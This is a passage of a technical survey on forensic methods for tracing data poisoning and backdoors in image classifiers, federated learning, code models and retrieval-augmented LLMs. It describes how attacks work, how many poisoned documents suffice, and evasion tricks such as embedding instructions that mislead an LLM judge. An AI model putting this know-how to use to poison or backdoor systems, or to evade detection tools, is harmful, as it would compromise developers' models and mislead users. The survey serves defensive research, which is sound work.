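$$I_{\text{IF}}(z,e)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,g(e)^{\top}H^{-1}g(z)$$

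The formula takes the sample's gradient, corrects it for the curvature of the average loss, given by the Hessian $H$, and estimates how much the resulting parameter change would affect the event. Removing one sample barely moves the parameters in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving them would quickly raise the loss on the other samples, but it moves them further in directions where the loss is flat.

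The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has more than 100 trillion entries. Programs therefore approximate the product without writing the matrix out. The computation is still slow, and Shan and colleagues could not finish it on ImageNet.

TracIn, a method by Pruthi and colleagues, avoids the Hessian by following the training itself. One training step on $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\,g(z)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the size of the step. To a first approximation, the loss on the event then falls by $\eta$ times the inner product of the two gradients. (The inner product multiplies the gradients entry by entry and adds up the results.) Adding these falls over a set $T$ of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, gives the sample's score:

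$$I_{\text{TracIn}}(z,e)=\sum_{t\in T}\eta_t\,\langle g_t(z),g_t(e)\rangle$$

This is the checkpoint version, without a constant for the batch size. It scores every sample at every checkpoint, whereas the original counts only the steps that used the sample.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, divide each gradient by its length:

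$$I_{\cos}(z,e)=\sum_{t\in T}\eta_t\,\frac{\langle g_t(z),g_t(e)\rangle}{\|g_t(z)\|\,\|g_t(e)\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

A hypothetical model with two parameters shows the difference. At one checkpoint, the gradient for the misread stop sign is (3, 4), which has length 5. The model has already learned the stickered training photographs well, so their gradients are tiny. It still has a high loss on a blurred but unpoisoned photograph, whose gradient is large.

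| Training photograph | Gradient | Inner product with (3, 4) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickered stop sign | (0.04, 0.03) | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Blurred honest photograph | (4, −2) | 4 | 0.18 |

TracIn ranks the blurred, unpoisoned photograph far above any single stickered one, while cosine similarity ranks the stickered ones higher. The 500 stickered photographs all push the model in the same direction, and their inner products sum to 120, thirty times that of the blurred photograph. Ranking samples individually by inner product hides this combined influence.

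The inner product estimates how much a sample reduced the event's loss. Normalising it to a cosine loses that estimate, because a sample that hardly moved the model then gets as much weight as one that moved it a lot. A high cosine score means that training on the sample moved the model in much the same direction as training on the event would. This is evidence that the sample was responsible for the event, but it doesn't measure the size of its contribution.

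### Why the plain scores overlook poison

Hammoudeh and Lowd built a deliberately easy test of this problem. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" to the training data. Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them always answered "airplane", so the 150 images clearly caused the behaviour. Yet across 30 networks, none of four established scoring methods consistently placed any of these images among the five most influential training samples for a new zero. Influence functions ranked frog photographs highest.

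The cause was the size of the gradients. The zeros look alike and nothing like the photographs, so the network learned them quickly, and their loss was typically several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs. A sample with a low loss has a small gradient, and all four methods multiply by that gradient or part of it. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. It affects successful poison most, because each poisoned sample helps the network learn the others. With normalised gradients, the five top-ranked samples were consistently zeros, and one measure of ranking quality improved up to 25-fold.

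Methods that use only the finished model are affected most, because the network has already learned the poisoned samples and their loss has fallen. Checkpoints from early in training help because the loss on those samples is still high. Gradient length also varies between layers. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's image models, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the length of the attack target's gradient. They therefore also tested a version that normalises each layer separately, so that these two layers do not dominate.

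### Finding the poison, and the target

They then tested the cosine score on four published attacks. In the speech attack, a burst of white noise causes a network to classify a spoken digit as the next digit up. The image backdoor used 150 poisoned images among 10,000. The other two attacks used no trigger in the usual sense. One used 50 poisoned sentences among about 67,400 film reviews to target a chosen phrase, and the other used 50 clean-label images among 25,000 to target a single photograph. Starting from one misclassified input, they removed the highest-scoring samples and retrained the model, repeating both steps until it classified the input correctly.

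| Attack | Success before | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Image backdoor | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Poisoned film reviews | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Clean-label images | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The procedure runs until the attack on the chosen input fails, so its effect on other inputs is a better measure of how well it works. On those inputs, the speech backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's fell from 90.5% to 11.9%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

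These results are good enough for repairing a model but are weaker evidence for accusing a contributor. In the film reviews, the method removed 0.02% of the clean data, about 13 sentences, along with 50 poisoned ones, so roughly one in five removed sentences was clean. For the image backdoor, it was about one image in four. Losing 50 good photographs does a developer little harm, but the vendor who supplied them might be held responsible for them.

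The same scores can also help determine whether an error was caused by an attack. The target of an attack has an unusual number of very strong influences, whereas an ordinary prediction rests on many weak ones. For each suspicious input, Hammoudeh and Lowd subtract the median influence from each training sample's influence and divide by a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot distort. If, say, the tenth-highest result is still extreme, a group of training samples is pulling the model towards this answer. The method identified the targets almost perfectly for the two backdoors and the film reviews. For the clean-label attack, it ranked the one true target first about three times in four.

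The method works only if the poison is rare, but not too rare. A handful of poisoned samples may not fill the top places in the ranking. If poison makes up around 10% of the data, as in several of Shan and colleagues' backdoor tests, it is too common to count as an outlier. An attacker can also try to keep the scores low. In the one such attempt that optimised the poisoned images, the ranking got only slightly worse.

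### Scoring whole contributors

Suppose a company has trained a model on data from ten hospitals and wants to know which hospital to question. Averaging the cosine scores over each hospital's data would hide a small number of poisoned images. If 50 of a hospital's 5,000 images have a score of 0.9 and the rest average zero, the hospital's mean is 0.009.

UTrace, the tool by Rose and colleagues, averages only the highest $k$ scores in each contributor's dataset:

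$$s_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}I_{(j)}$$

Here $I_{(1)}$ is the highest cosine score among contributor $i$'s samples, $I_{(2)}$ is the second highest, and so on. With $k=32$, the value used for CIFAR-10, the hospital in the example scores 0.9.

The choice of $k$ matters more than the example suggests. For a simple backdoor with four guilty contributors, the tool identified nearly all of them when $k$ was 32 but under 40% when it was 64. Rose and colleagues attribute the drop to clean samples entering the average. Each guilty contributor held about 625 poisoned images, more than enough to fill 64 places, so many of those images must have scored no better than clean ones. For an attack that mislabels a group of similar images, the best value was 256, but an investigator has to choose $k$ without knowing which attack took place.

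Every score needs gradients from the time of training, when nobody knows what the event will be. Full records would be enormous. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and 50 checkpoints, would produce about 110 terabytes of gradients at four bytes per number. Rose and colleagues keep only the gradient of the last layer and compress it to 64 numbers, which brings the total to about 640 megabytes. The compression multiplies each gradient by a matrix $G$ of random numbers, scaled so that $G^{\top}G$ is on average the identity matrix. For any two gradients $u$ and $v$,

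$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Gu)^{\top}(Gv)\big]=u^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\big[G^{\top}G\big]\,v=u^{\top}v$$

so the inner product comes out right on average. When an event arrives, the tool compresses the event's gradient with the same matrix and compares it with the stored ones. The contributors can have deleted their data by then.

Rose and colleagues set the accusation threshold as they did for unlearning, so that 0.1% of the ordinary errors made by clean models would trigger a false accusation.

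The UTrace experiments covered ten attacks on four datasets: CIFAR-10, small pictures of clothing, film reviews and malware. There were usually ten contributors, of whom one to four were malicious and split the poisoned samples between them. The table gives the share of malicious contributors that UTrace identified on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | One guilty | Two guilty | Three guilty | Four guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
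| BadNets | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| BadNets with noisy labels | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.3% |
| BadNets, every class shifted to another | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 78.3% |
| Subpopulation | 72% | 63% | 47% | 24% |
| Witches' Brew | 50% | 19% | 1% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 35% | 26% | 16% | 0.2% |

Gradients were better evidence than unlearning in most of these tests. Across all of them, UTrace wrongly flagged at most 0.15% of innocent contributors, while unlearning wrongly flagged up to 2.5%. UTrace's biggest gain came on BadNets with noisy labels, but that attack was built to defeat unlearning, so the comparison favors UTrace. Unlearning did better on Sleeper Agent, where it identified 79% of single culprits and UTrace identified 35%. Unlike UTrace, it also ranked contributors perfectly on the clothing pictures.

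Duplicated poison doesn't lower the scores, because a photograph's score at a given checkpoint depends only on its own gradient and the event's gradient, not on the rest of the training set. If vendors A and B each supply 250 stickered stop signs, each has more than enough to fill its 32 places, and both get a high score. Removing A's photographs would change little because B's remain, but A's photographs still pushed the model towards the error. A removal test checks whether the attack would have failed without a given vendor, while a gradient score indicates whether that vendor's data helped to teach the model the error. The gradient score is more useful when several vendors each supplied enough poison for the attack to succeed, because each can truthfully say that it would have succeeded without them.

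Yet the table shows that the tool identifies fewer guilty contributors as their number grows. One likely reason is that the tool standardises the scores, so a contributor has to stand out from the others. Suppose that guilty contributors all score 1 and innocent ones 0, and that the tool measures distance from the mean in ordinary standard deviations. One guilty contributor among ten lies 3 standard deviations above the mean, but four among ten each lie only 1.2 above it, because the extra guilty scores raise both the mean and the standard deviation. This affects the ranking less than the threshold. For Witches' Brew, the top-ranked contributor was guilty in every test, even with four guilty contributors, when the threshold caught none of them.

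The cryptography that keeps the data private makes the process slow. In the setting where servers might cheat, preparing the gradient records for CIFAR-10 took 1,372 hours, about half as long as preparing the unlearned models for Camel, the removal-based tool. Answering a question about one event then took around 200 seconds on a local network, compared with 27 for Camel. Rose and colleagues also gave all contributors nearly the same mix of classes, which real hospitals would not have.

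### Following each sample through training

Checkpoints are snapshots of the model during training. Rose and colleagues space them evenly because they cannot know when the model will learn an attack. If the model learns it very early or very late in training, few checkpoints will capture that learning.

*PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) records the training process in finer detail, following how individual samples affect the parameter updates over time. It adapts taint tracking, a software security technique that marks data from an untrusted source and follows the mark through a running program. The system uses the recorded lineage to attribute poisoning to samples and flags high-risk ones for rejection. It targets clean-label backdoors, on which UTrace and unlearning are both weak. It is closer to a defence than to a forensic tool, as this report uses the terms, because its purpose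 is to keep poison out. But an investigator would also want this kind of record after an attack.

### Tracing participants in federated learning

In federated learning, contributors keep their data. A server sends out the current model, each contributor trains a copy on its own data and returns the change in the parameters, and the server averages these updates into the next model. An investigator has no training samples to score, but the updates record how each contributor changed the model.

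Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, use that record in a tool called FLForensics. The server saves the model and all updates every ten rounds or so. When an attack event $e$ turns up, contributor $i$ gets the score

$$s_i=-\sum_{t\in T}\alpha_t\,\langle g_t(e),u_t^{(i)}\rangle$$

where $u_t^{(i)}$ is the contributor's update at checkpoint $t$, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha_t$ is the server's learning rate. This is TracIn with updates in place of sample gradients. The minus sign is there because an update is already a step against the gradient.

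The score can wrongly flag honest contributors when contributors hold different kinds of data. Suppose one contributor photographs mostly speed-limit signs. Its honest updates make the model more likely to label any image "speed limit", including a stop sign with a sticker, so the contributor scores as high as an attacker. When Jia and colleagues tested the score on its own, in most cases it flagged between a tenth and an eighth of the honest contributors.

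The tool therefore computes a second score, $s_i'$, in the same way for an image of random noise labelled "speed limit". The honest specialist pushes the model towards that answer too, so both its scores are high. The attacker taught the model to respond to a sticker, which the noise does not contain, so only the attacker's first score is high. The tool groups contributors with similar pairs of scores and keeps the groups whose average first score is positive. It then flags a group as malicious if its ratio of $s'$ to $s$ is no higher than the ratio for all the kept groups combined. If the specialists' scores total 5 for $s$ and 10 for $s'$, and the attackers' total 8 and 2, the ratios are 2 and 0.25. The combined ratio is 12/13, or about 0.92, so the tool flags only the attackers.

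Jia and colleagues tested three attacks on five datasets, mostly with 100 contributors, 20 of them malicious. The tool made no mistakes in 11 of the 15 combinations. In the other four, it missed at most 12.5% of the malicious contributors and wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the others. These are the best results of any tool in this section, but they rest on one randomly chosen attack event per dataset, whereas Shan and colleagues used 1,000 events for each combination. The records for CIFAR-10 took up 15 gigabytes.

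The tool's rule for accusing contributors flags somebody whenever any group has a positive average score, even if nobody is guilty. This happens because the overall ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so the lowest group ratio can never exceed it. In two tests where the trigger was so weak that the attack almost never worked, the tool flagged 10 of the 80 honest contributors and none of the 20 malicious ones. Jia and colleagues consider such results favorable, because an attacker who escapes the tool has an attack that fails. But an investigator who gives the tool an ordinary error, not caused by an attack, will still get a list of suspects.

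A preliminary check reduces this danger. If the two scores are similar in every suspicious group, the event looks like random noise and is probably a harmless error. The check recognised 48 of 50 attack inputs and 49 of 50 harmless errors. At that rate, 1,000 harmless errors would lead to about 20 false investigations, although 50 cases are too few to estimate the rate reliably.

Malicious contributors could sometimes evade the tool by attacking less often, but this weakened the attack. When they attacked in only a fifth of the rounds, chosen at random, the tool missed 35% of them, and the attack's success rate fell from 68% to 20%. The tool fails against attacks that make the model worse at everything, because they have no particular target to trace. It also needs a server with access to each contributor's individual update. Investigators can trace a malicious update only to the account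 that sent it. That account may belong to a victim, since Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker may have taken over a genuine participant's computers.

They also adapted the tool to ordinary training on a single dataset, treating each image as a contributor, and the result bears on the removal experiments. They took about 20,400 CIFAR-10 images, spread unevenly over the classes, and poisoned a tenth of them so that the trigger would make the model predict a common class. Poison Forensics, which had reached at least 98% precision in its designers' tests, found all the poison but also flagged 18.9% of the clean images, so only about 37% of the images it flagged were poisoned. The adapted tool flagged 0.8% of the clean images, for a precision of about 93%. This was one attack, run by a rival research group, but real-world data are seldom evenly balanced, and the tests by Shan and colleagues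 don't rule out such false alarms.

### How far to trust influence estimates

All these tools rely on the assumption that a score computed from gradients reflects what a sample did to the model. Hammoudeh and Lowd concede that influence methods often perform poorly, citing among others *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, a 2021 paper by Basu, Pope and Feizi. Part of the reason is that the influence function formula is derived for a strictly convex loss, with a single lowest point, and for training that has reached that point, but deep networks meet neither condition.

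Influence scores also depend on chance. Two identical photographs should have the same influence, but the original TracIn can score them very differently, depending on when each one came up in training. In the experiment with the handwritten zeros, the zeros' typical loss varied by seven orders of magnitude within a single pass through the data. Scoring every sample at every checkpoint removes this effect, but not the randomness of the training run itself. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a sample's influence varies considerably from one run to the next.

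One reply is that critics judge the estimates by the wrong standard. The formula describes a small shift from the finished model, while retraining without the sample starts again from random parameters and may produce a quite different model for reasons unrelated to the sample. A mismatch between the two therefore doesn't prove that the formula got the small shift wrong. This reply defends the mathematics more than its use in an investigation, where investigators usually need to know what would have happened without the data.

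Forensics needs only a correct ranking of the training samples, which experiments can check. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested rankings on unpoisoned data. They picked test images that a network got wrong 10% to 20% of the time, removed the training images with the highest scores for each, and retrained 20 models without them. Errors on the chosen images rose more than after random removals. This held for influence functions and both versions of TracIn. Normalising the gradients usually improved the ranking and never made it worse. Representer point, the fourth established method, uses only the network's last layer and did worse than random removal. The scores from the other methods therefore help predict the effect of retraining, at least for groups of samples in small networks that separate two classes, but they don't prove that any particular sample was responsible. An investigator who has a gradient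 ranking and the original data can get closer to proof by retraining without the top-ranked group, provided that the group includes every supplier of the same poison.

None of these experiments involved a model that generates text. The largest network, RoBERTa, classifies text and has 125 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. The tool needs a gradient for every training sample at every checkpoint, so the computation grows with scale. A million documents and ten checkpoints require ten million gradients. Shortcuts that work on images may not work on text. To save time, UTrace first selects candidate samples by their plain inner products and computes cosines only for those. On film reviews this first pass missed the poison, and Rose and colleagues had to compute the cosine for every sample.

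## Language model experiments: tracing a harmful output to fine-tuning files or retrieved documents

A coding assistant is a language model that suggests the next lines of a program. Suppose one suggests code that would let outsiders run their own code on a customer's web server. Tracing that suggestion is the same task as tracing the misread stop sign, but the tools built for image classifiers are hard to apply. Language models are trained on billions of words, so unlearning tests and per-sample gradients require a great deal of computation, and developers of large models seldom keep gradients from training. The cause may also lie outside the training data, because many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents when a user asks a question and inserts them into the model's input.

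Researchers have therefore developed methods that need neither stored gradients nor retraining. They search the training data for files that resemble the harmful output. They can also rerun the model without one of the retrieved documents and check whether the answer changes.

### How little poison an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, found that about 250 poisoned documents compromised models of all tested sizes to a similar degree. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a certain percentage of the training text, so the amount of poison would have to grow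 with the dataset. The number of poisoned samples needed was also nearly constant in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer adapts a finished model with a smaller dataset.

If a document has 1,000 tokens on average, the largest of these training sets holds 260 million documents, and 250 of them are about one in a million. A tool that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents would return about 260,000 of them. Models with 13 billion parameters are small by current standards, so the experiments don't show whether 250 documents would be enough for the largest systems. But more recent work by Clarke and colleagues also suggests that clean data offers little protection, since adding it strengthened some of their backdoors.

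### Searching for files that resemble the output

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool for tracing insecure code suggestions to fine-tuning files. It starts from the files and one attack event, made up of the unfinished program and the model's completion. In the paper's example, the program contains a comment about processing a web page template with a secure method. The model's completion loads jinja2, a library that builds web pages from templates, under the name "alias". It then builds the page with a function that doesn't neutralise code hidden in the page's content, although a safer function is available.

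CodeTracer uses an outside language model, GPT-4.1 by default, to turn this event into a structured description called a fingerprint. The fingerprint contains the type of vulnerability, a plain-language explanation of it, the malicious snippet, a standard form of the code without the programmer's variable names, and a list of disguises, such as loading the library under another name.

The next step reduces the number of files. A code encoder, which is a network that turns code into a list of numbers, gives similar lists to similar pieces of code. CodeTracer splits each training file into its functions, because a few malicious lines would hardly affect the encoding of a long file. The file's score is that of its most similar function:

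$$H(\hat c,d)=\max_{1\le i\le n}\ \text{sim}\big(f(\hat c),f(d_i)\big)$$

Here $\hat c$ is the malicious snippet, $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are the functions in file $d$, $f$ is the encoder, and sim is the cosine similarity. The tool keeps the 500 files with the highest scores. The outside language model then compares each file with the fingerprint and classifies the file as containing the same unsafe behaviour or not, and no step examines the coding assistant.

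Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on CodeGen, a family of code models from Salesforce. The fine-tuning data held 80,000 clean Python files from GitHub and usually 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for TrojanPuzzle, an attack that needs seven variants of each sample. The attacks taught the model to write code with one of three vulnerabilities: calling the unsafe template function, skipping the check of a web server's identity, or opening a service to every network the machine is on. The researchers tested eight published attacks on all three vulnerabilities, and two more, designed to evade CodeTracer, on the template vulnerability only. The sixteen competing methods were ten forensic tools, four defences and two programs for locating ordinary software faults.

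Across the eight published attacks, CodeTracer missed 0% to 3% of the poisoned files and wrongly flagged 25 to 72 of the 80,000 clean ones. Poison Forensics, the unlearning tool by Shan and colleagues, missed 17% to 89% and wrongly flagged 68 to 330 clean files. The table shows three attacks on the template case, including the one on which Poison Forensics did best. The precision figures are calculated from the published error counts.

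| Attack (success rate) | Tool | Poison missed | Clean files flagged | Precision | Success after removing flagged files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (52%) | CodeTracer | 1% | 40 | 33% | 2% |
| Simple (52%) | Poison Forensics | 63% | 163 | 4% | 40% |
| CodeBreaker, GPT version (65%) | CodeTracer | 1% | 36 | 35% | 1% |
| CodeBreaker, GPT version (65%) | Poison Forensics | 17% | 217 | 7% | 20% |
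| TrojanPuzzle (17%) | CodeTracer | 3% | 52 | 72% | 0% |
| TrojanPuzzle (17%) | Poison Forensics | 68% | 242 | 16% | 7% |

Gao and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.00 for CodeTracer, rounded to two decimal places. But in attacks with 20 poisoned files, only 22% to 44% of the files it flagged were poisoned. Like the gradient rankings, its results are good enough for repairing the model but are weak evidence against the people who wrote the flagged files.

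The comparison probably makes the older tools look worse than they are, partly because several were designed to trace documents in a model's input, not training files. Poison Forensics took 86 seconds per event here, far less than in most of its designers' tests. Gao and colleagues write that they used the official implementations, but the short time suggests that they ran a lighter version of the search. CodeTracer took 47 seconds and cost $0.33 per event.

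All three steps matter. In the template case, the tool missed 31% to 51% of the poison without the fingerprint, and 40% to 95% when it searched by ordinary text similarity. The choice of outside language model made little difference. Two attacks were designed to evade CodeTracer, one by padding the malicious function with unrelated code and the other by adding comments telling the judge to ignore it. The tool still missed only 5% and 2% of the poison.

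In a larger test with 8 million clean files, CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the poisoned files. Its false positive rate again rounded to zero, but this was inevitable because the judge receives only the files that the search step passes on. With a limit of 500, the tool can flag at most 500 files. For an attack with 20 poisoned files, the rounded rate therefore does not rule out a precision as low as 4%.

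### When resemblance and causation part

CodeTracer identifies files that contain the same unsafe behaviour as the output, but this doesn't prove that those files taught the model the behaviour. The removal results provide partial evidence that they did. After Gao and colleagues removed the flagged files, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, so the flagged groups must have included the cause. But when a group contains 20 poisoned files and 40 clean ones, this result doesn't show that any particular file was responsible.

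A file can resemble the output without having caused it. Programmers also use the unsafe template function by mistake, and the judge checks only for the unsafe behaviour, not for the trigger that activates the backdoor. CodeTracer may have flagged some clean files for this reason. The same problem arises when there was no attack and the assistant suggests insecure code because it is common on GitHub. The tool would still return a list of files, since Gao and colleagues assume that every reported event comes from a backdoor. They also assume that the model was clean before fine-tuning. If it wasn't, the tool may return files that only resemble the output and miss the real cause.

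In one test, they planted four attacks in the same training data, triggered only one, and report that CodeTracer found the right source with a false positive rate of 0.00. All four attacks taught the model the same template vulnerability in different disguises, and the fingerprint is designed to recognize a vulnerability however it is disguised. If the tool had wrongly flagged all 60 files from the other three attacks, the false positive rate would be 60 out of about 80,000, which still rounds to 0.00. The published rates therefore can't show whether CodeTracer distinguished the attacker responsible from the other three.

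Training data can also cause an output without resembling it. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a model learned to answer in German from lists of numbers. A search for files resembling a German answer would miss those lists and might instead return German text from honest contributors. The harmful training data that Balcells Obeso and colleagues found was mostly fiction and role-play, which may look nothing like the behaviour it produces.

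An investigator can combine the two kinds of evidence by using the resemblance search to reduce 80,000 files to about 60, then running removal experiments on those 60, which take much less computation than experiments on the whole set. If the files come from three suppliers, for example, the developer can fine-tune the model again without each supplier's files in turn, and then without each pair's, in case two suppliers delivered the same poison. Repeating the training this way is practical for fine-tuning but far less so for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, where a single run can take months.

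### How a retrieved document changes an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, the operator keeps a database of texts, often millions of them. A retriever program turns the user's question and every text into lists of numbers, picks the texts closest to the question, commonly five, and places them in the model's input. An attacker who can add texts to the database, for instance by editing a public website that feeds it, can influence the model's answers without altering the model. The planted text must rank high enough for the retriever to pick it and must steer the model towards the attacker's answer. In an example from *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), planted texts make a system name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI.

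Traceback can lead to a harmful document whose author was not attacking anyone. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of Google's AI Overviews, which once advised users to put glue in pizza sauce because the system had retrieved a joke from Reddit.

Before searching the documents, an investigator can ask the model the same question without them. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from the model itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this check on 100 harmless errors per dataset, and it recognised 97% of them. They don't report how often it would miss a real attack, which could happen if the attacker promoted a false answer that the model already gives without the documents.

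### Removing documents and running the model again

Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, give a simple example. A user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model receives three passages:

1. A correct passage names Canberra as the capital.
2. Another correct passage describes Sydney as the largest city but not the capital.
3. A planted "reference note" gives Sydney as the correct answer.

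The model answers "Sydney". The investigator runs it three more times, leaving out a different passage each time. The answer should change to "Canberra" only when passage 3 is left out, which would show that passage 3 caused the wrong answer. A search for the word "Sydney" would also have flagged passage 2.

Now suppose the attacker plants two copies of the note. Removing only one copy leaves the answer at "Sydney", just as removing one of two vendors with the same poison leaves a backdoor in place. An investigator could instead give the model one passage at a time and see which ones produce the wrong answer. This finds both copies but misses passages that produce the wrong answer only in combination. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one text states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither text alone supports the answer that Alice is taller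 than Charlie.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, handles both situations. It adds the texts to the input one at a time, records how much each raises the probability of the answer, and averages this over every possible order:

$$\phi(T)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(B_\pi(T)\cup\{T\}\big)-v\big(B_\pi(T)\big)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts, $\pi$ is an order, $B_\pi(T)$ is the set of texts that come before $T$ in that order, and $v$ is the probability of the answer given those texts. With two copies of the note, the one that comes first gets all the credit. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores ½. The table gives the scores for an idealised model whose probabilities are always 0 or 1.

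| Situation | Remove one text | Use one text alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either text is enough | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Both texts are necessary | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

Computing the exact Shapley value requires the model's response to every combination of texts. Five texts have 32 combinations, but 200 texts have more than anyone could test. Programs can estimate the value from a sample of the orders in which texts can be added, but an accurate estimate requires a large sample, which is slow to test.

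TracLLM, the tool by Wang and colleagues, reduces the work by scoring groups of texts. To find the five most important of 200 texts, it could start with ten groups of 20, score each group, keep the best five and split them in half. Repeating this narrows the groups to single texts in six rounds, with at most ten groups to score in each. TracLLM also averages only the largest contributions, such as the top 20%, because an important text can contribute almost nothing in many orders. For example, the text about Alice and Bob raises the probability of the answer only if the text about Bob and Charlie is already there.

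In a test on Natural Questions, a collection of questions with a database of 2.7 million texts, the tool found 89% of the texts planted by PoisonedRAG, a standard attack. However, the investigator has to choose how many texts the tool returns, and it returns that many even if fewer, or none, caused the harmful output.

Cui and Liu's tool, RAGCharacter, traces the answer to a few words within a passage. It first masks the wrong answer in the highest-ranked passage that contains it. If that doesn't change the model's answer, the tool masks whole passages, then sentences in the most influential passage, then shorter phrases, and runs the model again each time. Finally, it repeatedly halves the best phrase to find the shortest piece of text whose removal changes the answer. A round takes at most about 30 runs. If the wrong answer persists, the tool leaves the masks in place and searches again,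 for up to three rounds, which would not be enough to mask five independent copies one by one.

This level of detail is useful because a planted sentence may sit in an otherwise accurate passage that the operator wants to keep. Cui and Liu measured how well the marked characters matched the planted ones using F1, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. Averaged over six language models, F1 ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions, depending on the attack, and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. Up to 13% of the marked text on Natural Questions and up to 23% on MS MARCO had not been planted. Tools that flag whole passages scored far lower, partly because F1 counts every word in a flagged passage that wasn't planted as a mistake.

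The test counted only events in which the model's answer matched a planted one. The four open-weight models gave a planted answer in 40% to 95% of cases, while GPT-5 mini did so in 3% to 10% and usually declined to answer. RAGCharacter uses the wording of the wrong answer to guide its search, so Cui and Liu warn that it may do better on attacks that state the false answer openly.

### Judging and scoring documents

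RAGForensics, from *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), retrieves the texts closest to the question and uses a language model to judge which of them are responsible for the wrong answer. It removes those texts and retrieves again, because other poisoned texts further down the list can take their place. It stops when the model finds no poisoned text among the top results.

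Zhang and colleagues, much the same team, later found a serious weakness in RAGForensics. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts, it missed at most 1% of the poison in five attacks that promote a false answer, but 54% to 87% in four attacks that make the system refuse to answer. The planted texts in the refusal attacks contain instructions, which the team concludes caused the judge's errors. Even after the operator removed the texts that RAGForensics had flagged, these attacks succeeded 55% to 97% of the time across five datasets.

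Their newer tool, RAGOrigin, depends less on a judge's opinion. It ranks the texts in the database by similarity to the question and runs the model on them in batches of five, in order. It stops when only half of the batches so far have reproduced the wrong answer. If the five highest-ranked texts are poisoned and the next five are clean, the first batch reproduces the answer and the second doesn't, so the tool stops with ten candidates.

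RAGOrigin then gives each candidate three scores. One is the text's similarity to the question according to the retriever. Another uses a small language model to measure how well the text predicts the words of the question. The third measures how strongly the text leads to the wrong answer $r$:

$$GC(u)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P\big(r_j\mid u,q,r_1,\dots,r_{j-1}\big)$$

Here $u$ is the text, $q$ is the question, and $r_1,\dots,r_m$ are the tokens of the wrong answer. The tool puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them, and splits the candidates into two groups with k-means clustering. It flags the group with the higher average.

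In the nine main attacks, RAGOrigin missed less than 1% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean candidates. The candidates are a short list of texts, not the whole database. On Natural Questions, about half of them were poisoned in several of the attacks. If a list contains five poisoned and five clean texts, a 3% false positive rate means roughly one wrongly flagged text in every seven investigations. RAGOrigin is therefore far more precise than CodeTracer, which flags dozens of clean files per event.

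The clustering step needs clean texts for comparison. When Zhang and colleagues limited RAGOrigin to the five texts the model had received, it missed 35% to 80% of the poisoned texts in six of the nine attacks. This is probably because the five texts were often all poisoned, and the method always makes two groups, so it had to label some of them as clean. Always making two groups also means it will flag some texts after an error that poisoning didn't cause, so the check without documents has to come first.

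The tool also remained accurate against attackers who knew how it worked. They added clean text to the planted passages, combined texts aimed at different questions, or optimised strings of characters to lower two of the three scores. On Natural Questions, the tool identified almost all of these poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the clean candidates.

### Looking inside the model

When a language model produces a word, it gives each earlier word in its input a set of attention weights, numbers that determine how much information from that word enters the computation. *AttnTrace* (2025), from the group behind TracLLM, uses these weights to trace an answer to texts in the input. According to the summary by Gao and colleagues, it averages the weights over only the most relevant words, because the average over all words is noisy, and repeats the measurement on random subsets of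 the texts to make the influential ones stand out. *AttnTrace* reports significantly better results than earlier methods. Its evidence is indirect because a large weight doesn't prove that the answer would change without the text. Operators who rent a closed model usually can't see the weights at all.

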